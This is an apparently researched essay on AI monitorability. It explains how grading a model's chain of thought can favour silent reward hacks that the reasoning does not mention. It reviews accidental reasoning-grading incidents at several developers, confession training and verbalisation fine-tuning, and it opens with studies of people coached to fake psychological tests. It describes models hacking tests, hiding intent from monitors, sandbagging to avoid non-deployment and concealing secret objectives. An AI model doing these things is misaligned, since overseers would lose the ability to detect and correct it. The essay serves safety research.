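*The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* describes an early experiment on integrity tests. An overt test asks directly about behavior such as theft, while a covert one infers honesty from general personality questions. Participants took both tests after one of five sets of instructions. Some simply took the tests, some tried to look good without help, and the rest were coached for the overt test, the covert test or both. The coaching consisted of simple rules for answering and instructions for keeping validity scores low. It raised scores on the overt test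 far more than unaided faking did. Neither coaching nor faking seemed to work on the covert test.

In a follow-up experiment, by contrast, coached people scored no higher on integrity tests than people who faked without help, but they largely avoided claiming unlikely virtues. Coaching only helped them evade the scale meant to catch fakers, so an employer looking only at integrity scores would have seen no sign that it mattered.

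Coaching can also raise personality scores while barely changing scores on a validity scale. In an experiment with 192 people in a situation that encouraged faking, coaching raised scores on the five main personality traits by an average of 0.76 standard deviations. The gains ranged from 0.48 for conscientiousness to 0.97 for extraversion. Scores on the impression management scale rose by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Because the uncoached participants also had reason to fake, the 0.76 is roughly what coaching adds to ordinary faking.

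Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants receive this coaching, and an employer hires the 100 people with the highest scores on one trait. If the coached applicants gain 0.76 standard deviations and are otherwise like the rest, about 26% of them are hired, compared with 8% of everyone else. An impression management cutoff that flags 10% of the uncoached applicants would flag only 11% of the coached ones. Correcting the trait scores by subtracting a quarter of each applicant's impression management score, measured in standard deviations, would reduce the coached applicants' advantage by only about 0.015 standard deviations.

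### Coaching outside the laboratory

In a 1995 survey by Wetter and Corrigan, nearly half of lawyers thought they should give clients specific information about psychological tests. Suhr and Gunstad report the figure as 47–48% and say that this information included validity measures. A later survey asked about actual practice and found that lawyers typically spent up to an hour preparing clients for a neuropsychological evaluation, and commonly discussed the content of the tests, the detection of faking and the symptoms of brain injury. Some lawyers may mention validity scales to encourage honest answers, but a client who intends to fake can use the same information.

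Coaching in hiring leaves less of a record, but *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* (2011) found indirect evidence of it at one large retailer. The study analysed online personality tests from 32,311 applicants for management jobs. Some applicants used only the two ends of the answer scale, which the researchers called blatant extreme responding. Over several years, this became more common among applicants who already worked for the company, but not among outsiders. The most likely explanation is that employees were sharing a rumour about how to pass.

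Some of these employees failed the test and chose to retake it. Their scores rose substantially, and they gave blatantly extreme answers more often. By contrast, Hogan and colleagues had found almost no improvement among rejected applicants who reapplied for a job after six months. The retailer's employees may have differed because they could ask colleagues who had passed. If so, people learn much more about faking a test from talking to someone who has passed than from failing it themselves.

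This coaching was detectable only because the advice was crude. If other applicants had learned to give high but believable answers, their questionnaires would have looked normal. The retailer's data are therefore good evidence that coaching happens, but they don't set an upper limit on how common it is.

Chatbots could give such advice to people without helpful colleagues. An applicant can describe a job and ask which personal qualities the employer probably wants, which is the hiring equivalent of symptom coaching. To provide useful test coaching, the chatbot also has to know how a particular questionnaire checks for faking. For well-known tests, much of that knowledge is in published research. Rüsseler and colleagues warned in 2008 that patients could prepare for an evaluation by reading about these tests online.

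### Where the scales hold up

Some tests have worked fairly well despite coaching. *The validity of the letter memory test* found that a test for feigned memory loss remained relatively accurate. Springman and Vandenberg (2009), in *Effects of Test-Strategy Coaching on Measures of Competency to Stand Trial*, found that coached and uncoached fakers performed similarly on measures of whether a defendant is fit for trial. *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test* asked people to feign attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on a visual task. All three groups of simulators, who received different instructions, made more errors than genuine patients, and coaching produced no significant difference among the simulator groups.

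Walczyk and colleagues say the Word Memory Test may be more vulnerable to coaching than other tests of its kind, and cite research suggesting that a long structured interview is less vulnerable. The interview combines many ways of detecting faking, so avoiding one kind of mistake isn't enough to escape detection. But it also wrongly flags genuine patients more often than its manual indicates.

Passing one scale doesn't guarantee passing several. Suppose coaching leaves three scales each able to catch half of fakers while wrongly flagging 10% of honest people. If their errors are independent, at least one scale will flag 87.5% of fakers, but also 27% of honest people. Requiring two flags still catches half of fakers and reduces false alarms to about 3%. This works only if the scales measure different signs of faking. The F scale and a scale that uses the same method on later items would probably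 fail together, because the same advice lowers both scores.

The experiments could also overstate or understate the effect of real coaching. Most simulators are students. Rüsseler and colleagues note that theirs were probably above average in intelligence, and in the early experiment on integrity tests, more intelligent participants tended to fake more successfully. But a real claimant may spend an hour with a lawyer and care far more about the result than a student earning course credit.

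Simulation experiments also leave out the possibility that a warning may persuade people not to fake. A simulator who responds to a warning by answering honestly has disobeyed the instructions, and Puente-López and colleagues excluded participants who reported poor compliance. In such an experiment, a warning can only change how people fake. The retailer's applicants, however, could choose whether to fake. A year after introducing its test, the company added an interactive warning against faking, and the spread of blatantly extreme answers slowed. Telling people about a check can therefore deter some of them while helping the rest evade it, and the balance depends on how many were determined to fake anyway.

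Practice does not necessarily have the same effect as coaching. McMahon and colleagues had 40 uninjured people answer telephone questionnaires about pain and stress four times, twice honestly and twice while pretending to have a workplace injury. Their second attempt at faking produced much the same scores as their first. But nobody told them whether the first attempt had been convincing, whereas a model in training receives a reward after each attempt.

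## What happens when a model's written reasoning is graded

When a grader reads a model's chain of thought, the reward for each attempt depends partly on what the model wrote there. As in the software example at the start, penalizing reasoning that describes misconduct may reduce the misconduct, or it may only reduce how often the model writes about it.

### How a penalty favours silent hacks

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task that is too hard for it. Four are honest and fail the tests. Three are reward hacks that the model plans openly in its reasoning, and one is a silent reward hack, which the reasoning doesn't mention. Passing the tests, by whatever means, earns 1 point, and failing earns 0. A common type of reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a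 negative result less likely. The table gives these results under four policies.

| Policy | Honest failure | Open hack | Silent hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Subtract 0.8 points for an open hack | −0.20 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Subtract 1.5 points for an open hack | +0.06 | −0.44 | +1.06 |
| Discard open hacks | −0.20 | (none) | +0.80 |

Without a penalty, training reinforces open and silent hacks equally. With a penalty of 0.8, training stops reinforcing open hacks but reinforces silent ones more strongly. It also makes honest attempts slightly more probable, but the probability of silent hacks rises far more. Discarding open hacks raises the probability of silent hacks as much as the 0.8 penalty does, even though it doesn't lower any attempt's reward.

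A penalty may still reduce hacking early in training, when silent hacks are rare. If all four hacks in the group were open, the penalty of 1.5 would favour the honest attempts. The penalty also does less harm on tasks the model can solve, because an honest success earns the same point as a silent hack.

The effect of grading a model's written reasoning depends largely on how easily the model can hack without writing about it. A hack that ends the program before the tests run takes one line of code, so the model can leave out the plan without making the hack any harder. A hack that takes many steps to work out is harder to do without writing about it, as METR found with its more difficult hints. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, early 2025) found that strong optimisation against a monitor can teach a model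 to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave.

### The penalty in Google's small run

Google saw the same pattern by accident in the small training run mentioned earlier, which was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage Cheng quotes from the Gemini 4 Argon report, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the run, while hacking terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. Silent hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks.

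Suppose the features Google counted track real hacks, so that hacks themselves rose by 26%. Then 100 hacks, 11 of them silent, would become 126 hacks, 46 of them silent. Open hacks would fall from 89 to 80, so a developer who counted only those would conclude that hacking had fallen by 10%. Even if hacking hadn't risen at all, silent hacks would have gone from 11 to 36 per 100.

The 61% drop probably overstates how much worse a monitor would perform. It is a drop in word count, so a model that goes from mentioning a hack five times to mentioning it twice has cut its hacking terms by 60% but still disclosed the hack. If a monitor caught every hack the model mentions in its reasoning, missed every hack it doesn't mention, and correctly cleared 95% of honest runs, its true positive rate would fall from 89% to 64% and its g-mean² from 0.84 to 0.60, a serious loss, though it would still catch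 most hacks.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, because reinforcement learning on flawed tests can increase hacking without any penalty on the reasoning. Two small runs can also differ by chance.

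### Accidental grading in released models

In May 2026, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar accident in the training of several released models, with a more reassuring result. OpenAI had built a system to detect graded reasoning and scanned past training runs with it. It found that some of the language models used to grade transcripts had access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these graders scored 1.5% of the attempts.

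OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training probably hadn't done much damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines two reasons for this conclusion. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability, as measured by the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant while the error lasted. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability unaffected, but did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

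Redwood Research mostly agreed and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts are about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's measurements to detect.

OpenAI checked whether graders that saw the reasoning agreed with blind graders, which didn't see it, about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. If the two blind graders disagree 3% of the time, this check could miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. One per cent of 1.5% of attempts is only 1.5 in 10,000. But Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text), in which case 1.5 billion of them would have been under pressure. That may be more than researchers used in almost any published experiment on how quickly reinforcement learning damages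 monitorability.

Redwood also imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score only in those. That is 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts (the review multiplies the percentages incorrectly and gives a figure ten times as high). Over a long run, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without any change in its scores on monitorability tests. A monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, because the model would still plan them in writing, but developers would lose the earlier warning that the model had such goals. Redwood puts the chance that the error suppressed something like this at about 3%.

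OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one applied it to more samples than the accident did in any released model, and OpenAI found no substantial change in the properties of the reasoning it checked. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but notes that reinforcement learning may change others faster, including how often a model makes a rare admission.

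Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger share of its training. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also given graders access to the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so.

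Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first technical error. It suggests that somebody could have found the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the graders saw. A sample of that size would include at least one case of an 8% error 99.98% of the time, but would catch a 0.01% error only about 1% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in many transcripts and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

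The criticism is fair, though Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on the chain of thought, so protecting it was not one of the company's main priorities. The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI's scan later showed that the reasoning was not entirely free of it, which suggests that developers and their critics cannot be confident about this without checking.

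### Why the results differ

The share of attempts in which graders see the reasoning is a poor measure of how much pressure the model is under. Suppose a production run has ten million attempts, graders see the reasoning by mistake in 1.5% of them, and seeing it changes the score in 1% of those cases. The error then changes 1,500 scores. A small run of 5,000 attempts would have the same number of changed scores if a penalty on the reasoning changed 30% of them. Redwood's estimate assumes that the damage depends roughly on the absolute amount of pressure, so these two runs would do similar damage. If the millions of other attempts in the production run dilute the effect, the small run would do much more damage. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against its assumption, but it doesn't offer much evidence for it.

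Timing may also matter. Later training can weaken a habit that a model picked up early, but little training remained after the earlier error in Opus 4.6. Redwood therefore thinks that even an error affecting under 0.01% of episodes could plausibly have changed the model's behaviour.

A better explanation for the contrast between Google and OpenAI is that their graders responded to different things. Google penalized shortcuts, and a written plan to take one is strong evidence of a shortcut, so the reasoning could directly lower the reward. Meanwhile, the tests still rewarded successful hacks. OpenAI's graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, so the model had little to gain from changing it. Max Kaufmann and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model's reasoning can become obfuscated when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output, which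 fits Google's run.

Experiments with length penalties fit this explanation, because these penalties put pressure on the reasoning without favouring any particular content. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reached that conclusion after comparing three ways of rewarding short reasoning across three models. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, two small models trained on mathematics became more faithful on a hint test as their reasoning got shorter, and the gain remained when the researchers compared reasoning of equal length. But in one earlier experiment, models trained with a length penalty learned to reward hack while reasoning in Chinese. A grader can also encourage disclosure, as in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which gives the highest reward when the reasoning openly attributes the answer to a planted cue.

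The two companies also measured different things. Google counted silent hacks, the specific behavior its penalty encouraged, while OpenAI used a broad set of monitorability tests. Those tests could have missed the change if OpenAI's graders had suppressed one rare kind of admission. Because the incidents differ in dose, timing, grader and measurement, comparing them can't isolate the effect of each factor. How the graders responded to the reasoning is still the most likely main cause of the different results, since a grader whose scores don't depend on the reasoning puts no pressure on it at any dose.

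### When graders see only outputs

Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't stop training from changing it. An attempt consists of reasoning c followed by an output o, and the algorithm adjusts the model in proportion to

A × gradient of [log π(c | q) + log π(o | c, q)],

where q is the prompt, π is the model, and A is the reward minus the group average. The first term covers the reasoning. If an output earns a high reward, the reasoning that came before it also becomes more probable, even if no grader has read it.

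Suppose a grader subtracts 1 point when the final answer includes an admission that the model took a shortcut. The answer includes this admission 50% of the time when the reasoning mentions the shortcut and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The average penalty is then 0.5 points for reasoning that mentions the shortcut and 0.05 points for reasoning that omits it. Training therefore favours omitting it by 0.45 points, even though the grader never saw the reasoning.

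Grading a model's answers can also affect its written reasoning, because the same model writes both. A model that learns to sound careful and innocent in its answers may write its reasoning the same way. Jacob Drori and colleagues (2025) reported in *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* that grading outputs alone can make reasoning less revealing. In Redwood's article on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this spillover has affected Claude models more than the accidental grading did. Greenblatt thinks Claude models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, partly because they don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output and sometimes reason in the output, where graders can see it.

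In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported another indirect source of pressure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained open-weight models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes, such as ending the program before the tests finished. The models could earn 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for formatting their reasoning correctly, but no grader judged the reasoning's content. The prompt described the loopholes and included instructions not to use them and to keep the reasoning faithful to the output.

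Golechha and colleagues compared two training runs of a small Olmo model that differed only in whether they included a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The model learned to hack at similar rates in both runs. With the penalty, it far more often wrote reasoning that led towards an honest solution before submitting a hack. The researchers were cautious about this because they had only a couple of such comparisons. Later runs of a larger Olmo model with more random seeds, and of a Qwen model, showed the same pattern.

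A KL penalty can favor silent hacking because it applies to the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose the original model writes an explicit plan to hack once in a million attempts, and follows such a plan with a hack half the time. Suppose it also goes from honest-looking reasoning to a hack once in 10,000 attempts. The KL term is then about ln(2,000,000), or 14.5, for a model that always hacks openly, and ln(10,000), or 9.2, for one that always hacks silently. With β = 0.02, the weight in the run with the penalty, the silent model is penalized 0.11 points less per attempt. With β = 0, there is no difference. A KL penalty can limit how far a model exploits a flawed reward, but it can also keep the reasoning looking like that of a model that has never hacked.

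### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested whether a faulty reward for outputs is enough to make reward hacking hard to monitor. They trained two copies of each of three open-weight models on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and the other with a misspecified reward that favours something other than what the prompt asks for. The prompts contained no planted hint, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by noticing that the reasoning mentioned one.

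In one task, the prompt set a word limit, and the model had to exceed it to earn the faulty reward. In another, the model scored two responses that people had liked equally, one from Gemini and one from Claude, and the faulty reward favoured Gemini. The third task was to write code, and the faulty reward was for passing some but not all of the tests. Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy called reward description training. The table gives averages across the three models, using the version of g-mean² that adjusts for hacks the model would have produced anyway.

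| Task | Hack rate under the faulty reward | g-mean² | g-mean² with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Scoring responses | 98% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Coding | 62% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The copies trained on the correct reward hacked only 5% of the time on average. Under the faulty reward, the monitor flagged just 18% of the hacks, and its average score of 0.13 was worse than a coin flip. In the first task, the models discussed how to stay within the word limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor raised the average score by only 0.09. It caught no additional hacks in the scoring task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which model had written a response.

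Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the faulty reward no longer contradicted it. The average g-mean² barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, which suggests that the contradiction was not the main problem.

The experiment shows that models can learn hacks that their reasoning hardly reveals, even when nobody has penalised the reasoning. It does not establish the title's claim that faulty rewards degrade monitorability, because it had no easily monitored version of the same hacks as a baseline. These hacks also take little planning. Reinforcement learning can make long answers more likely without the model ever planning to break the length limit, so there may have been no plan for the reasoning to omit.

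The remedy used another language model to examine attempts from the first training run, with their rewards, and guess what the reward favoured. One guess was that it favoured answers longer than 1,351 words. Yan and Hewitt then trained a fresh copy of the original model with this description in half of its prompts, but updated it as if the description had not been there, so that it would learn to write about the reward without seeing the description. The share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%.

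The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so the remedy mostly made hacking visible without stopping it. It also caused false alarms, especially in the scoring task, where the monitor flagged models that had learned from the correct reward. A developer who can accurately describe the flaw might do better to fix the reward. Still, the method can reveal a flaw nobody suspected, and it doesn't require knowing the correct reward in advance.

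### The case for leaving reasoning ungraded, and its cost

The usual advice is not to base rewards on the content of the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, likens ungraded reasoning to a model's activations. Training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. Ungraded reasoning also gives developers something close to a held-out measure. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, who interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (2026), call it the most informative signal monitors currently have.

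The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, where appropriate, to avoid training the chain of thought for any purpose other than improving outputs and actions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi takes the stricter position that developers should never train on the signal they use to catch misbehaviour.

The policy makes developers give up one of their best training signals. Even if a monitor catches a model planning to cheat in thousands of attempts, the developer can't lower the reward for those attempts. Baker and colleagues call this loss a monitorability tax. Discarding the flagged attempts doesn't avoid the problem, as the example with eight attempts shows. Developers can use the monitor's findings to fix the tests, which removes the reward for both open and silent hacks. But Yan and Hewitt point out that nobody can check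 complex tasks perfectly, and training will keep reinforcing hacks that exploit any remaining flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend publishing models' internal reasoning, because publication would pressure developers to clean it up. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what a company chooses to report. Redwood found OpenAI's account of its accident reasonable if readers trusted the company, but not convincing if they suspected it of selecting the evidence.

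Even a developer that never grades reasoning may end up with a model whose reasoning is uninformative. Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on a habit of leaving things out, and grading a model's outputs still affects its reasoning. Redwood thinks either could plausibly have done more damage than the 1.5% of attempts that OpenAI graded by mistake, and warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in tests of unreleased models, several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Developers who leave reasoning ungraded therefore need to keep measuring how much it reveals.

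## Rewarding models for admitting what they did

Penalising a model for revealing misconduct gives it a reason to keep quiet. Developers can reverse the incentive by rewarding the model for disclosing what it did, without lowering its reward for doing it. A model that hacks a test would keep its reward for passing and get an extra reward for admitting the hack. This doesn't discourage hacking, but it could make hacks much easier to find.

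### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this incentive on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers the user as usual, and graders score the answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. A system message then asks for a separate report, called a confession, in which the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that applied, assesses whether its answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

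A separate grader scores the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its assessment is and how well it covers uncertainties. This score affects the reward for the confession but not for the answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used 25% of training episodes for confessions and the rest for ordinary tasks.

The two rewards have to stay separate. Suppose a successful hack earns 1 point, and the model earns another if the grader accepts its account of what it did. Suppose also that the grader accepts every honest confession and half of all false denials. Confessing then earns 2 points, and denying earns 1.5 on average. If the developer subtracted more than 0.5 points for each confessed hack, denying would earn more. ML Safety Newsletter similarly warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour would favour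 dishonest, malicious models as well as honest, benign ones.

### When honesty earns more

Confession training favours honesty if the grader is more likely to accept an honest confession than a false one. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coding problem so hard that a genuine solution has only a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so hacking is the better strategy for the answer. If the model can also fool the confession grader half the time by denying the hack, honesty still earns more as long as the grader accepts an honest confession more than half the time. That shouldn't be difficult, because the model can point to the code that cheats.

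The OpenAI researchers tested this by using the same weak grader for answers and confessions. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to label sentences with the required number, such as "(12)", regardless of their actual length. As training went on, the grader missed more failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

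This is good evidence that training with an easily fooled grader can still produce honest confessions. But word counts are a favourable case, because even a weak grader can check a sentence's length once the model confesses that it is wrong.

Critics point out that the condition can fail for subtle misconduct. Suppose a model tampers with a test so cleverly that the grader would notice only 0.1% of the time, but the grader would misunderstand and reject an honest explanation 5% of the time. An honest confession would earn the reward 95% of the time, while one that lists a few trivial faults and leaves out the tampering would earn it 99.9% of the time. The model would therefore score better by seeming self-critical while hiding the tampering.

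A related objection is that training may teach a model to report what the grader would conclude instead of what the model knows. Suppose the grader is right in 95 of 100 cases and always wrong about the other five, which all involve the same type of hack. A model that reports the truth earns the reward 95 times, while one that predicts the grader's verdict earns it 100 times. Random errors would not create this advantage, because the model couldn't predict them. Training might still produce honest reports if the model starts out strongly inclined to honesty or predicts the grader poorly. Both objections are more serious for models that understand their graders well and can hack in ways the graders don't recognise.

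### What the trained model confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as hacking, breaking instructions and making things up. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

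Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that its misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, rather than that it wasn't sure whether it had misbehaved. Training changed little when the model had done nothing wrong. Even before training, it usually said so or didn't mention the behaviour.

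Results on a sandbagging test appeared to get worse. The prompt told the model that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. In most cases counted as missed confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. However, the motive separates sandbagging from ordinary error, and a grader can check a wrong answer much more easily than a motive. A model could therefore get most of the available reward by confessing what it did without saying why.

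The format of a confession also limits what it reveals. Barak and colleagues gave confessions to monitors in some of the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, and in many cases the monitors did worse than with the chain of thought. This is partly because those tests often check whether a hint influenced the model, while a confession covers whether the model broke instructions. A fixed list of objectives may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. However, OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they could be useful if future models' reasoning becomes unreadable.

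### Faults the model doesn't know about

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

A small replication with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, supports this explanation. The model had to write five sentences of 12 or 18 words each and label them with their lengths. Its confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, though more than 80% of its paragraphs still relied on false labels. In a separate test of models without confession training, most of the incorrect confessions disappeared when the prompt made the models number every word before reporting, which suggests that they had been failing to check their work rather than hiding what they knew.

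The replication is weaker evidence about whether an imperfect grader is enough, because it scored the confessions with a program that counted words accurately. The honesty produced by the training was also fragile. When the instructions told the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it confessed only about 3% of its failures, with or without the training.

It can also be hard to tell confusion from concealment. In the sandbagging test, the researchers knew about the deployment threshold because they had put it in the prompt. In an ordinary task, a model that admitted its answers were wrong but not why it gave them would look confused. OpenAI's explanation of the misses is plausible, but it is least reliable for misconduct that developers most need a confession to reveal.

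### Indiscriminate admissions

If a reward credits true admissions but doesn't penalise false ones, a model can maximise it by admitting to everything. Its confessions would then be as useless as a monitor that flags every run. OpenAI's reward should discourage this because it scores accuracy, but attempts to fix other problems could bring back the incentive to confess falsely.

For example, a developer might add a bonus for confessing a serious fault, to encourage models to admit subtle tampering. Suppose an ordinary accepted report earns 1 point, and the grader understands and accepts an honest explanation of the tampering only 20% of the time. An accepted confession must then earn at least 5 points to match, on average, a report that leaves out the tampering. But a well-behaved model could now earn more by inventing a serious fault, if the grader believed it more than 20% of the time.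 The model would resemble a person faking bad, who reports symptoms they don't have.

Some models make false admissions even without training that rewards admissions. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about four traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct claimed to have each trait in 17.5% to 20% of answers, while two Qwen models did in 0% to 2.5%. Some of these admissions may have been true, since a model can invent citations without special training. But a developer who saw only Llama's rate after confession training might wrongly attribute it to the training, so it is important to measure false admissions before that training.

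Training can teach a model to admit errors without teaching it to admit errors it didn't make. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answers a factual question and then says whether its answer was true. Half of the answers were correct and half were false, so a model that always admitted an error would have been wrong half the time. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate these examples rather than rewarding it.

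They then gave the model much longer tasks. In some, the instructions included a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told the model never to reveal it. When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having such an objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one in 0% to 1% of cases. It revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. Training did not significantly change how often the model carried out the secret objective.

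This is the best evidence here that admitting small errors can generalise to admitting serious misconduct without many false positives. It has two important limits. First, the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model could read it. A model might find it much harder to report an objective it had acquired in training. Second, the tests used equal numbers of cases with and without a secret objective. If only one case in 1,000 had one, and the method caught 97% of them with a false positive rate of 1%, only about 9% of admissions would be true.

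### Teaching a model to state what influenced it

Developers can also train a model to disclose reward hacking before reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to hack. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this method, which they call verbalisation fine-tuning, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of hint.

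The researchers first used two kinds of hint to find cases where the model switched to the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. For each case, they took the reasoning the model had written without the hint. A stronger model then edited it as little as possible so that it reached the hinted answer and openly gave the hint as the reason. When the hint hadn't changed the answer, the researchers kept the original reasoning. They then trained the model to imitate these examples.

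Next came reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward. On 90% of questions, the model earned the reward only by choosing the hinted wrong answer. Turpin and colleagues compared the method with no preparation and with earlier training that taught the model to ignore hints. Their main measure was

share of answers that silently follow a hint = (1 − disclosure rate) × share of answers that follow a hint.

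The table gives averages for the five kinds of hint that played no part in the preparation.

| Preparation | Silent use of hints before reinforcement learning | Silent use afterwards | Disclosure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 88% | 11% |
| Training to ignore hints | 2.5% | 99% | 1% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 6% | 6% | 94% |

All three models learned to follow the hints at least 99% of the time, so they differed almost entirely in how often they disclosed it. A developer who compared the methods before reinforcement learning would have chosen to train the model to ignore hints, which turned out worst. That training had made the model less likely to use hints but also less likely to mention them. The faulty reward then taught it to use hints again but did not restore its tendency to mention them.

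Verbalisation fine-tuning raised disclosure from 8% to 43%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 94%, even though no grader rewarded disclosure. This probably happened because rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning before it, and the fine-tuned model often reached the hinted answer by writing about the hint.

The model could score well on this measure by blaming a hint every time one appeared, and it nearly did. Before reinforcement learning, it refrained from blaming the hint in 97% of cases where the hint hadn't affected its answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of this rate and the disclosure rate, was 68%. It rose to 77% during training but later fell to 57%. If the disclosure rate was 94% at that point, the model refrained from blaming the hint in only 20% of the cases where the hint had no effect.

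Turpin and colleagues reply that the hints drove almost every answer by then, so mentioning them every time was nearly always right. They expect this problem to be smaller when only some tasks reward hacking. That is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the 94% whether the model was tracking its own reasons or mentioning hints by habit. The higher balanced accuracy earlier in training is better evidence that it could tell when a hint had driven its answer.

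The admissions also became less informative. After fine-tuning, the model often named both the hinted answer and the answer it would otherwise have favoured, but by the end of training it usually said only that it had a hint. Even on questions without hints, it sometimes claimed to be biased towards an option it had considered first. Turpin and colleagues couldn't tell whether those claims were false or described real biases.

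They also warn that the method could backfire on complex tasks. If a model can't carry out a hack without reasoning about it in writing, teaching it to write about hacks may help it discover new ones.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Confession training and verbalisation fine-tuning both require developers to decide what a model should disclose. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that needs no labels for misconduct. The reward encourages a model to write reasoning from which an observer could predict its output.

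The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model is equally likely to fix a bug or to rig the tests. If its reasoning always reveals which it will do, the mutual information between reasoning and output is 1 bit, the same as the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If its reasoning reads the same either way, the mutual information is zero. For a prompt X, reasoning Z and output O, the definition is

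I(O; Z | X) = average of log [π(o | x, z) ÷ π(o | x)],

where π(o | x, z) is the probability of the output given the prompt and the reasoning, and π(o | x) is its probability given the prompt alone.

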